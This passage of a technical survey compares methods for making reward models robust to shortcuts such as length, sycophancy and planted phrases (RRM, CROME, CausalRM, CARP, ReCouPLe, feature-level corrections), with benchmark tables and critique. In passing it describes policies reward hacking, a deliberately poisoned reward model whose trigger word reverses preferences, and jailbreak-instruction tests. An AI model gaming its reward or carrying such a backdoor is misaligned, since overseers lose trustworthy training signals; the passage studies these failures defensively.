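The method also does not address a reward model's bias toward agreeing with the user, because responses that endorse the user's error and responses that correct it are both preferred over a response to a different prompt.

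### What re-pairing achieved

Liu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on 700,000 comparisons from eight public datasets. Their pairwise model reads two responses together and predicts which is better, rather than scoring each separately. Many of the re-paired examples were too easy to be useful, so they took a random half and kept those on which an ordinary model's predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. Together with the original comparisons, this made 2.4 million examples.

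| RewardBench accuracy, % | Ordinary | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77 | 96.51 |
| Chat Hard | 51.54 | 65.57 |
| Safety | 78.54 | 83.90 |
| Reasoning | 94.58 | 90.62 |
| Average | 80.61 | 84.15 |

The largest gain was on Chat Hard, while accuracy on reasoning fell by 4 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code. In a model with 2 billion parameters, reasoning accuracy also fell, by 2 points, and the average rose only from 71.0% to 72.3%.

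They then used the models to label training data for policies. The following table includes ODIN, a method that learns separate scores for length and quality. MT-Bench rates answers to two-turn questions on a scale from 1 to 10, and the AlpacaEval 2 win rate is corrected for length.

| | Ordinary | ODIN | RRM | RRM without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench score | 7.27 | 8.39 | 8.31 | 8.44 |
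| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, % | 33.5 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| Average length (characters) | 2,416 | 1,559 | 1,723 | 1,722 |

RRM greatly improved on the ordinary model, but so did ODIN, which targets only length. Much of RRM's benefit may therefore come from removing the length shortcut. Leaving out the tied pairs made little difference, so most of the benefit came from pairs in which a response written for the prompt beat one written for another prompt.

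The improvement persisted under stronger optimization. When the models chose the best of 64 responses, the win rate was 62.8% with RRM and 40.5% with the ordinary model, and the responses RRM chose were about 40% shorter.

Another test used an artifact unrelated to length. The researchers put "Sure, here is the response:" before 10% of the chosen responses in the training data. They then added the phrase to between 5% and 50% of a policy's responses and had each reward model choose the best response. The ordinary model chose responses with the phrase more often than RRM did, even though nothing in RRM's training labeled the phrase as a shortcut. An experiment with planted emoji gave a similar result.

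Some of the new labels are wrong. A harmful response that raters rejected is labeled the winner when it is paired with a response written for another prompt, and a safe and a harmful response are labeled a tie if neither fits the prompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using a separate safety model to filter such pairs.

### Editing quality instead of the shortcut

Re-pairing provides many examples of relevant answers beating irrelevant ones, but it adds nothing about what makes one relevant answer better than another. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, therefore edit the features that should affect the score. Their method is called CROME:

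1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, lists five attributes that matter for the prompt, such as accuracy and completeness.
2. It improves the rejected response on one attribute, or makes the chosen response worse on one, and tries to leave everything else alone. The better version wins.
3. A further query checks that only the intended attribute changed.
4. The researchers pair responses with an unrelated prompt and label them as ties.

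The language model has to decide which attributes count as quality, though nobody has to name the shortcuts. In one example, a user asks for a table of two causes of global warming, and the model lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. Format is often a shortcut, but it counts as quality here because the user asked for a table. To make the answer less accurate, the editor writes that greenhouse gases warm the planet by making the sky brighter. The choice of attributes is partly arbitrary. On 50 prompts, the lists from two language models shared an average of 3.5 to 3.7 of the five attributes.

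With D again the difference between two scores, CROME minimizes

Σ −log σ(D) over original and quality-edited pairs + λ · Σ −½ [ log σ(D) + log σ(−D) ] over ties

The tie term is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points. The experiments use λ = 1. (The paper prints the tie term with the opposite sign, which would push tied scores apart and is presumably a misprint.)

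The edited response is labeled as preferred when the editor has improved the original and as rejected when the editor has made it worse. If both kinds of pair are equally common, the editor's habits of phrasing do not predict the label.

### CROME's results

Srivastava and colleagues started with about 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. They filtered the new pairs much as Liu and colleagues had and ended up with about 3.5 times as many examples as the original data. They trained Bradley–Terry reward models and pairwise models, using the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as the base model.

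| Accuracy, % | Ordinary | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback validation data, Bradley–Terry | 74.6 | 74.8 | 74.0 |
| RewardBench, Bradley–Terry | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| reWordBench, Bradley–Terry | 61.5 | 65.7 | 69.8 |
| UltraFeedback validation data, pairwise | 74.6 | 75.2 | 74.0 |
| RewardBench, pairwise | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| reWordBench, pairwise | 60.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |

CROME did slightly worse on data like the training data and better elsewhere, as one would expect if it relied less on shortcuts. On RewardBench, it beat RRM by 5.3 points with pairwise models but by only 2.0 with Bradley–Terry models, and its Bradley–Terry model scored 3.3 points below RRM's on Chat Hard. On the newer RewardBench 2, CROME beat RRM by 1.6 points overall but did worse on mathematics and on following precise instructions.

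CROME's performance relative to RRM on reWordBench varies widely between tests. In a comparison of pairwise models, CROME led by an average of 9.1 points across 23 alterations. It led by 51, 50 and 28 points on three of the four tests that add jailbreak instructions (text meant to get around safety training). Without those four tests, its average lead would be about 4 points. CROME did 31 points worse than RRM when the test appended other code to the answers. The researchers rebuilt reWordBench for this comparison because its makers had not released it.

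Length seemed to affect CROME much less. On RewardBench pairs where the correct response was at least 100 tokens shorter, CROME was 83% accurate, compared with 68% for RRM and 64% for the ordinary model. Some of this gain may come from better judgements about safety, because refusals of harmful requests are usually short.

Srivastava and colleagues also used the pairwise models for best-of-N sampling, with GPT-4 as the judge. CROME's advantage over RRM grew with the number of responses to choose from. With 4 responses, CROME's choice won on 28% of prompts and lost on 14%. With 32, it won on 45% and lost on 22%. The remaining comparisons were ties.

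On harmful requests, however, a more thorough search made every model choose harmful responses more often:

| Harmful requests that succeeded, % | Best of 2 | Best of 8 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.8 | 38.5 | 42.1 |
| RRM | 32.5 | 38.2 | 41.7 |
| CROME | 32.2 | 36.4 | 39.4 |

CROME only slowed the increase. Policies trained with its labels had a length-controlled win rate of 59.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 56.2% for RRM and 52.4% for the ordinary model, although their responses were only 4% shorter than the ordinary model's.

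### When better answers are also longer

An earlier version of the paper, by Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), also titled *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, offers a theorem to explain why editing quality should remove shortcuts that nobody has named. The theorem treats every attribute as either present or absent and assumes that the true reward depends only on quality attributes and pairs of them. It also assumes that no quality attribute causes a shortcut, so an ideal edit changes one quality attribute and leaves every shortcut unchanged.

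Under these assumptions, a regression that favours solutions with few nonzero weights can recover the true reward from m edited pairs. With k quality attributes and ℓ shortcuts, the error is at most roughly proportional to

R · ( 1/k + √( log(k + ℓ) / m ) )

where R is the total size of the true weights outside a set of the largest ones. The number of shortcuts matters little because it appears only inside a logarithm. If k is small, going from 100 shortcuts to 10,000 raises the second term by only about 40%. If the true reward depends on few enough attributes, R is zero and the recovery is perfect.

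The assumption about shortcuts conflicts with the paper's description of the method, which gives the example of a response's length changing with its clarity. The final version drops the theorem but keeps this discussion, in which Srivastava and colleagues say that editing a response's quality can also change some shortcut features.

Edits to completeness can still teach a reward model to favor length. Adding missing details usually makes an answer longer and removing details makes it shorter, so the longer version is preferred both when the editor improves a rejected response and when it damages a chosen one. The symmetry between these edits cancels the editor's habits but not the link between length and preference. If the longer version were preferred in 90% of such pairs, a reward model using only length would give it a weight of log 9, or 2.20, on them. Edits to conciseness have the opposite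 effect, so the overall effect depends on the mix of attributes.

Srivastava and colleagues checked the edited pairs for two shortcuts, length and sycophancy. Length differences clustered more tightly around zero than in the original comparisons, and the edits hardly changed sycophancy ratings. These results are reassuring about both, but CROME is also meant to handle shortcuts that nobody has thought to measure.

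The ties under unrelated prompts are meant to keep the model from learning shortcuts from features, such as length, that edits change unintentionally. If a complete, long answer and an incomplete, short one are equally irrelevant, the model should score them equally. But as with RRM, a model can still ignore length in irrelevant answers and reward it in relevant ones. Srivastava and colleagues say these ties teach the model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant, which is weaker than not rewarding them at all.

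The theorem also leaves out the original comparisons, in which shortcuts do predict the label. CROME trains on them together with the edited pairs.

### Which pairs produce the gain

Srivastava and colleagues compared several kinds of ties. Besides using unrelated prompts, they paired a response with its paraphrase, and they rewrote the rejected response to match the chosen one's quality while keeping its own style. The table shows how many percentage points each version was ahead of RRM for pairwise models.

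| Training pairs added to the original data | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
| Quality edits only | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Quality edits and unrelated-prompt ties | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| Quality edits and paraphrase ties | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| Quality edits and matched-quality ties | 3.4 | 12.5 |
| Quality edits and both unrelated-prompt and matched-quality ties | 4.6 | 11.3 |

Quality edits produced most of the gain on both benchmarks. Adding the unrelated-prompt ties, which the researchers chose for the main method, helped on RewardBench but slightly reduced the gain on reWordBench, the more direct test of invariance. These figures don't support the paper's claim that adding any kind of tie improved on quality edits alone.

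Matched-quality ties gave the best results on reWordBench, which fits the argument about the loophole. Both responses in such a tie are relevant and about equally good, so a model that rewards style in relevant answers gets these pairs wrong. These ties are also the hardest to make, and Srivastava and colleagues found that the rewritten responses did not perfectly match the quality of the chosen ones.

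### Causal design or the editor's knowledge

When a language model inserts factual errors or repairs incomplete proofs, the edits carry information about good answers into the training data. CROME uses Gemini for these edits, so its gains could come mostly from that information, with the causal design contributing little.

Srivastava and colleagues tested this by having each editor judge RewardBench pairs directly. They also repeated the training using a weaker editor, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

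| Accuracy, % | Gemini 2.0 Flash as editor | Gemma 3 27B as editor |
|---|---|---|
| Editor judging RewardBench directly | 85.0 | 83.0 |
| CROME on RewardBench | 87.8 | 85.2 |
| CROME on reWordBench | 73.1 | 67.9 |

For comparison, the ordinary pairwise model in this experiment scored 80.6% on RewardBench and 60.0% on reWordBench, and RRM scored 82.5% and 64.7%.

CROME beat its editor in both cases, and the researchers conclude that it does more than copy the editor's judgements. That seems right, but knowledge could still have passed from the editor to CROME. The editors judged the pairs without a list of attributes or any special prompt, and CROME had also learned from UltraFeedback's labels. A language model may be able to write a subtly wrong answer even if it would miss the same error when judging quickly. The researchers similarly say that their method draws out knowledge that the editor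 fails to use as a judge.

Replacing Gemini with Gemma, a weaker editor, provides more direct evidence. The gain over the ordinary model fell from 7.2 to 4.5 points on RewardBench and from 13.1 to 7.9 on reWordBench. Since the method was the same, nearly 40% of the gain depended on the stronger editor. The rest could still come from Gemma's knowledge.

CROME's accuracy on safety was 87%, compared with 77% for the ordinary model and 75% for RRM. This gain looks like knowledge transfer from Gemini, which edited the training responses and scored 86% itself. On reasoning, however, CROME reached about 94%, ahead of Gemini's 91%.

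The amount of data does not explain the gains. Giving RRM 50% more examples left its RewardBench accuracy almost unchanged, at 82.6%, while CROME still reached about 86% with a third less data. The quality of the original comparisons seems to matter, since CROME led RRM by only 1.9 points on reWordBench with 20,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset.

In another test, the researchers replaced the attributes chosen for each prompt with a fixed list: emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice. Accuracy on RewardBench dropped considerably. The choice of attributes therefore matters, but the better attributes came from the language model, so the result could also reflect knowledge transferred from that model to the reward model.

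RRM is better evidence that rearranging data helps, because it uses no editor and takes its labels from which prompt each response was written for. On UltraFeedback, it raised RewardBench accuracy by 4.3 points for Bradley–Terry models but only 1.3 points for pairwise ones.

A fairer test of CROME's causal design would ask the same editor to make the same number of responses better or worse, without separating the attributes. Another would have Gemini relabel the original comparisons. Srivastava and colleagues ran neither test, but if either approach did as well as CROME, the editor's knowledge would be the simpler explanation for CROME's gains.

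## Splitting the model's representation into causal and non-causal parts

Another approach splits the reward model's internal representation of a response into two parts and computes the score from only one. It aims to work without the named attribute that penalties require, the editor that edited pairs require, or the environments that IRM requires. If training sorted the features into the correct parts, the score would be counterfactually invariant to every shortcut in the unused part, including shortcuts nobody had thought of.

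### The two codes in CausalRM

*InfoRM* (2024) introduced a simpler version with a single code. The reward model compresses its representation of the response into this code, a short list of numbers, and computes the score from it. An information bottleneck is meant to keep the information that predicts the raters' choices and drop the rest.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, added a second code to hold the rest. Their method, CausalRM, works as follows:

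1. A language model reads the prompt and response and produces a vector h, its final-layer activations at the last token.
2. Linear layers turn h into a causal code of 128 numbers and a non-causal code of 512. For each number, they output a mean and a variance, and training draws the number at random from that normal distribution.
3. The reward head, a linear layer, computes the score from the causal code alone.
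4. A decoder reconstructs h from the two codes together.
5. An adversary, also a linear layer, learns to predict the raters' choices from the non-causal code.

A gradient reversal layer sits between the non-causal code and the adversary. It flips the sign of the adversary's gradient on its way back to the rest of the network, so each training step improves the adversary and also changes the code to make the choices harder to predict. The full objective, with the weights from the experiments, is

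L_pref + 0.001 · KL_c + 0.001 · L_rec + 0.001 · KL_n − 0.05 · L_adv

| Term | What it measures | Role |
|---|---|---|
| L_pref | Bradley–Terry loss of the score | Puts what predicts choices into the causal code |
| KL_c | Information in the causal code | Removes what the score does not need |
| L_rec | Squared error in reconstructing h | Stops the codes from discarding everything else |
| KL_n | Information in the non-causal code | Keeps this code from growing without limit |
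| L_adv | Bradley–Terry loss of the adversary | Removes what predicts choices from the non-causal code |

For a number with mean μ and standard deviation s, the information penalty is ½(μ² + s² − 1 − log s²). It is zero when μ = 0 and s = 1 for every response, since the number is then pure noise.

### Results for reward models and policies

Yang and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on comparisons of mathematical solutions and on HH-RLHF dialogues. They tested an ordinary reward model, InfoRM, and GoalRM, which adds an objective meant to make preferred and rejected responses easier to tell apart. The out-of-distribution tests used other problem collections and preference datasets.

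| % | Ordinary | GoalRM | InfoRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy, mathematics, similar data | 67.9 | 68.3 | 66.1 | 70.1 |
| Pairwise accuracy, mathematics, OOD | 83.0 | 82.2 | 82.5 | 85.6 |
| Pairwise accuracy, dialogue, similar data | 70.6 | 71.1 | 70.8 | 72.3 |
| Pairwise accuracy, dialogue, OOD | 59.7 | 60.7 | 59.8 | 62.3 |
| Policy's correct answers, mathematics, similar data | 67.8 | 72.5 | 48.0 | 74.0 |
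| Policy's correct answers, mathematics, OOD | 83.1 | 88.5 | 49.9 | 89.6 |

CausalRM beat the ordinary model by 2.6 points of pairwise accuracy in both out-of-distribution tests, but neither test reversed a known shortcut. The out-of-distribution mathematics problems were also easier for every model than the familiar ones. The gains could therefore come from reducing any kind of overfitting.

Reinforcement learning with CausalRM raised the policy's OOD accuracy in mathematics from 80.0% to 89.6%, only 1.1 points higher than with GoalRM. In the OOD dialogue tests, where a language model compared the responses, CausalRM's policy beat the policy trained with the ordinary reward model on 51.3% of prompts and lost on 16.1%. It beat GoalRM's policy on 31.6% and lost on 17.8%. CausalRM's policy also won both comparisons when two other models were used as judges.

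With InfoRM, the policy's OOD accuracy in mathematics fell from 80.0% to 49.9% while its reward rose. Yang and colleagues traced this to formatting, as the policy increasingly wrote incomplete solutions without the boxed final answer required for grading. The drop may therefore overstate how much mathematical ability the policy lost.

Another of their tests suggests that the final answers disappeared because they barely affected the score, so the policy gained little from writing them. They changed only the final answer in a solution, from right to wrong or the reverse, and checked whether the score moved in the right direction. It did in about 86% of cases with CausalRM and 64% with the ordinary model, but in fewer than 30% with InfoRM.

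*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports much better results for an extended version of InfoRM, which generalized better than an ordinary reward model. Responses that exploited the reward model were also outliers in InfoRM's latent representation, which could help developers detect reward hacking. The detection tests included Llama 2 policies on AlpacaFarm's general instructions, which don't require a boxed answer for grading.

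The comparison with InfoRM is also weaker evidence for the second code's benefit than it seems. Yang and colleagues ran InfoRM with its recommended bottleneck weight of 0.1, a hundred times the weight they used in CausalRM, whose own accuracy started to fall at 0.01. Their figures for CausalRM without the split match InfoRM's to the decimal, so both sets appear to come from the same run. The weaker bottleneck may therefore account for part of the 3.1-point OOD gain in mathematics that they attribute to the split.

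### How a shortcut can stay in the causal code

CausalRM's objective has no term that distinguishes a predictive shortcut from quality. In the earlier example with two websites, the longer response wins 80% of the pooled comparisons and the better one wins 75%. If the non-causal code contained length, the adversary could predict 80% of the choices, so the adversarial term penalizes encoding length there. Leaving length out of both codes would make h harder to reconstruct. Putting it in the causal code lowers both the reconstruction error and the preference loss, so all three terms favour treating length as causal.

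Only the bottleneck penalizes encoding length in the causal code, but the penalty is weak and applies to quality in the same way. Suppose one number in the code has a mean of 1 for the longer response and −1 for the shorter, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The information penalty is 2.3 per response, or 4.6 per comparison, which adds 0.0046 to the objective after weighting. Leaving length out would raise the average preference loss from 0.42 to 0.56, an increase of 0.14, which is about 30 times the weighted penalty.

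The adversary leaves the non-causal code with only features that don't predict the raters' choices. An ordinary reward model would also learn to ignore these features, given enough data. With limited data, it may pick up chance correlations, so keeping such features away from the reward head could improve accuracy on new data. But this would not remove the shortcuts that raters actually favour.

The paper's appendix offers a theorem on when the wanted features are *identifiable*, meaning that the learned code contains exactly those features, up to a reversible change of coordinates. The theorem assumes that the data come from several environments, that only the shortcuts' behaviour differs between them, and that the wanted features determine the reward in the same way everywhere. It also needs three conditions:

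- **Variability.** Any event that depends on the shortcuts has different probabilities in at least two environments.
- **Invariance.** The learned causal code has the same distribution in every environment.
- **Minimal sufficiency.** The wanted features contain all the information about the reward and nothing superfluous, and the learned code is also enough to predict the reward.

The proof uses the invariance condition. If the code depended on length, some range of its values would be more common in one environment than in another, which the condition rules out. The code therefore depends only on the wanted features. It cannot merge values of those features that matter for the reward, so it keeps all their information.

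This doesn't answer the objection, because the theorem assumes an invariant code and CausalRM's training does nothing to produce one. It uses no environment labels, and its training objective has no term that compares the code across environments. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that recovering causal features from observational preference data is still an open problem in general. They suggest that measured proxies for shortcuts or data from several environments could give stronger guarantees.

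### The planted phrase

One experiment is harder to reconcile with the objection. Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the HH-RLHF training data. When only one response in a pair has the phrase, that response is the chosen one 94% of the time, so the phrase is the kind of shortcut that should end up in the causal code. In the test data, they added it to 30% of the chosen responses and 30% of the rejected ones.

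| Pairwise accuracy with the phrase, % | Similar data | Change from training without the phrase | OOD | Change from training without the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2 | −11.4 | 53.9 | −5.8 |
| GoalRM | 62.2 | −8.9 | 56.9 | −3.8 |
| InfoRM | 66.8 | −4.0 | 57.3 | −2.5 |
| CausalRM | 70.6 | −1.7 | 61.2 | −1.1 |

If the researchers added the phrase to each test response independently, 42% of pairs had it in exactly one response. A model that always followed the phrase but was otherwise as accurate as CausalRM would then lose about 9 points. CausalRM lost 1.7, so it seems to have mostly ignored a highly predictive shortcut. It also did better than an MMD penalty that targeted the phrase directly, which reached 67.1% on similar data.

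The reason is unclear. Removing the bottleneck on the causal code lowered accuracy on similar data by only 0.5 points, while removing the adversary lowered it by 3.3. Removing the information penalty on the non-causal code lowered it by 6.7 points, the most for any single term, even though the reward head never uses that code. This suggests the effect passes through the language model, which both codes share and which CausalRM also trains. The adversary's reversed gradient also reaches the language model and may have weakened the phrase in h before the split. If so, it could also weaken wanted features that easily predict choices.

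A classifier trained to detect the phrase from each code could test this explanation, but Yang and colleagues report no such test. The result also covers only one fixed phrase, which is unrelated to response quality. Length and agreement with the user are much harder to separate from content.

To measure sensitivity to length, the researchers grouped mathematical solutions by length and compared the groups' average scores. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the MMD penalty and 0.12 for ODIN. Like the correlations reported for PRISM, these figures pool responses to different prompts, so they are weak evidence about what a policy could exploit.

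### What would identify the wanted features

Ng and colleagues proved two results about what would be enough to separate the causal part of the representation. In the first, the designer measures a proxy for the shortcut, such as length, and the method recovers the features that are independent of that proxy. This requires naming the shortcut, which the approach was meant to avoid, and, like the independence penalties, it can discard thoroughness along with length. CARD, their method based on this result, had a worst-case accuracy of 63% in their test with a planted agreement phrase and 60% in their test with concepts, well above both the ordinary reward model and the MMD penalty.

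The second result needs no proxy but requires several annotators whose tastes differ. Each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of some subset of the features, and under further technical conditions the data are enough to identify the features that all annotators use. If one annotator values quality and length while another values quality and formatting, the only feature they share is quality. The method works only if every annotator uses all the wanted features and no shortcut appeals to every annotator, so it fails, as IRM does, when all annotators share a taste for length. Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a proxy.

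### Checking whether a response matches its prompt

Information about the prompt can supplement the raters' choices. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a decoder to predict a representation of the prompt from the response alone. Their method, CARP, assumes that a response's representation is the sum of a part that reflects the prompt's intent and an artifact unrelated to the prompt.

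The decoder's input comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. The researchers trained the decoder on 20,000 prompts, each with four responses that share an intent but differ in style, so the stylistic differences should average out.

Let s be the decoder's squared error, which is low when a response makes its prompt easy to recover. With D again the difference between the two scores, the reward model minimizes

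−log σ( D + k · ( s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) ) )

A model flexible enough to fit the data makes the expression inside σ equal to the score difference an ordinary reward model would learn. The new score is therefore the ordinary score minus k·s. CARP leaves the ordinary model's shortcuts in place and offsets them with a penalty for poor matches. Suppose padding adds 1.4 points to the ordinary score. If it also raises k·s by 1, padding still increases the new score by 0.4 points, but if it raises k·s by 2, padding lowers the new score by 0.6.

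Padding seems to raise the decoder's error. In 300 tests, its error was lower on the original response than on a longer or more sycophantic rewrite 87.7% of the time. But the error distinguished chosen from rejected responses no better than chance (48.7%). The error therefore adds information about relevance but almost none about which of two relevant answers is better.

| RewardBench accuracy, % | Ordinary | RRM | CARP |
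|---|---|---|---|
| 2-billion-parameter model | 72.5 | 75.5 | 74.5 |
| 9-billion-parameter model | 83.2 | 85.9 | 86.8 |

RRM, the re-pairing method, gave similar gains on the same data. When the 9-billion-parameter models chose the best of eight responses, CARP raised the length-controlled win rate from 48.3% to 49.9%, but the uncorrected rate stayed at 41.0%. In a test that compared longer and shorter rewrites of the same answer, the ordinary model scored 24.6% and CARP scored 48.0%, where 50% would mean no preference for either length. CARP also ranked a relevant rewrite above one that drifted off topic 64.2% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the ordinary model.

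Relevance is a poor guide to quality when the right response departs from the request. A refusal looks off-topic, so Lu and colleagues switched off the extra term for the about 7% of training pairs in which the chosen response matched its prompt much worse than the rejected one. Safety accuracy still fell from 89.7% to 88.2%. The researchers also warn that CARP may reward false answers that stay on topic. An answer that repeats the user's mistaken suggestion, for example, could match the prompt very well.

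### Asking raters for their reasons

Raters can also say which feature mattered to them. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) pairs each comparison with a written reason, such as "the cube is larger". The method, ReCouPLe, has been tested only on simulated robots, so it provides no direct evidence about language reward models.

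A fixed language model turns the reason into a vector ψ and the description of the task into a vector θ. A trainable network turns the robot's attempt into a vector φ, and the score is φ·θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

φ_reason = ( φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖² ) ψ

φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

The method applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the score from φ_reason alone. The stricter version also penalizes the squared difference between the two attempts' scores from φ_rest, so that φ_rest cannot explain the choice between them. A further term stops φ_reason from accounting for the whole score.

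In the main experiment, a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always had one colour in training and the other in testing. The table gives average accuracy after the colour swap for the stricter version. The middle column shows a rival method that uses the reasons in an extra loss but doesn't split the vector.

| Accuracy after the colour swap, % | No reasons | Reasons without a split | ReCouPLe |
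|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, numerical inputs | 71.0 | 71.0 | 88.0 |
| Four tasks, numerical inputs | 86.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Two tasks, images | 42.0 | 55.2 | 84.7 |
| Four tasks, images | 70.5 | 88.9 | 98.5 |

The split helped most with only two tasks. Removing the penalty on the remainder lowered accuracy in the two-task numerical test from 87.2% to 72.6%, close to the result without reasons.

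The reasons alone don't solve the identification problem, because training determines φ and the network could learn to represent red along the direction for "larger". In these experiments, though, the larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others while the reason stayed the same, so the tasks worked much like environments in which the shortcut reverses. A language reward model would need similar variation, such as the same reason attached to both long and short winning answers.

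The method doesn't need a reason for every comparison. When only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons, accuracy on the picking task was 78.3%, compared with 82.0% when all of them did. But these reasons were generated automatically and were always correct. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real ones may be noisy or costly to collect. For example, a rater swayed by length might sincerely write that the longer answer was more thorough.

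### Correcting a finished reward model

Developers can also intervene on a reward model's internal features without changing its weights. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for features that cause rankings to flip after changes that should not matter. The researchers paraphrased responses, and they also tried adding a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one. They also tested a model that earlier researchers had deliberately poisoned, inserting the trigger word that reverses its preferences. They kept only pairs that the model had ranked correctly before the change and incorrectly after it. It is debatable whether some of these flips are errors, since a warning that a correct answer may be misleading arguably makes the answer worse.

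A sparse autoencoder turns the activations of a middle layer into 16,384 features. The first correction suppresses the 200 features whose average activation rises most after the alterations. The second adds a weighted sum of all the features to the score. The weights are trained to restore the right ranking on altered pairs while changing the scores of normal responses as little as possible. The table shows results for the poisoned model on HH-RLHF.

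| Flipped rankings restored, % | Paraphrases | Warnings and endorsements | Trigger word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing the selected features | 35.4 | 50.4 | 95.1 |
| Suppressing 200 random features | 34.8 | 27.0 | 14.1 |
| Learned correction | 26.6 | 92.0 | 21.3 |

Suppressing the selected features worked very well against the trigger word, and the random control shows that the choice of features mattered there. Suppressing random features worked equally well for paraphrases, so the method had not found what made the model sensitive to wording. After suppression was used to correct for paraphrases and for warnings, the model also misranked 15 to 18% of the unaltered pairs it had ranked correctly. With the learned correction, it misranked only 2 to 4%.

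Both corrections need examples of the failure, so the designer has to anticipate it at least roughly. On a different reward model, the learned correction restored 81.3% of the rankings flipped by warnings and endorsements of the kind it was trained on, and 68.7% when their wording was new. It restored 20.5% of the rankings flipped by paraphrases, and 17.8% when a different language model had written the paraphrases.
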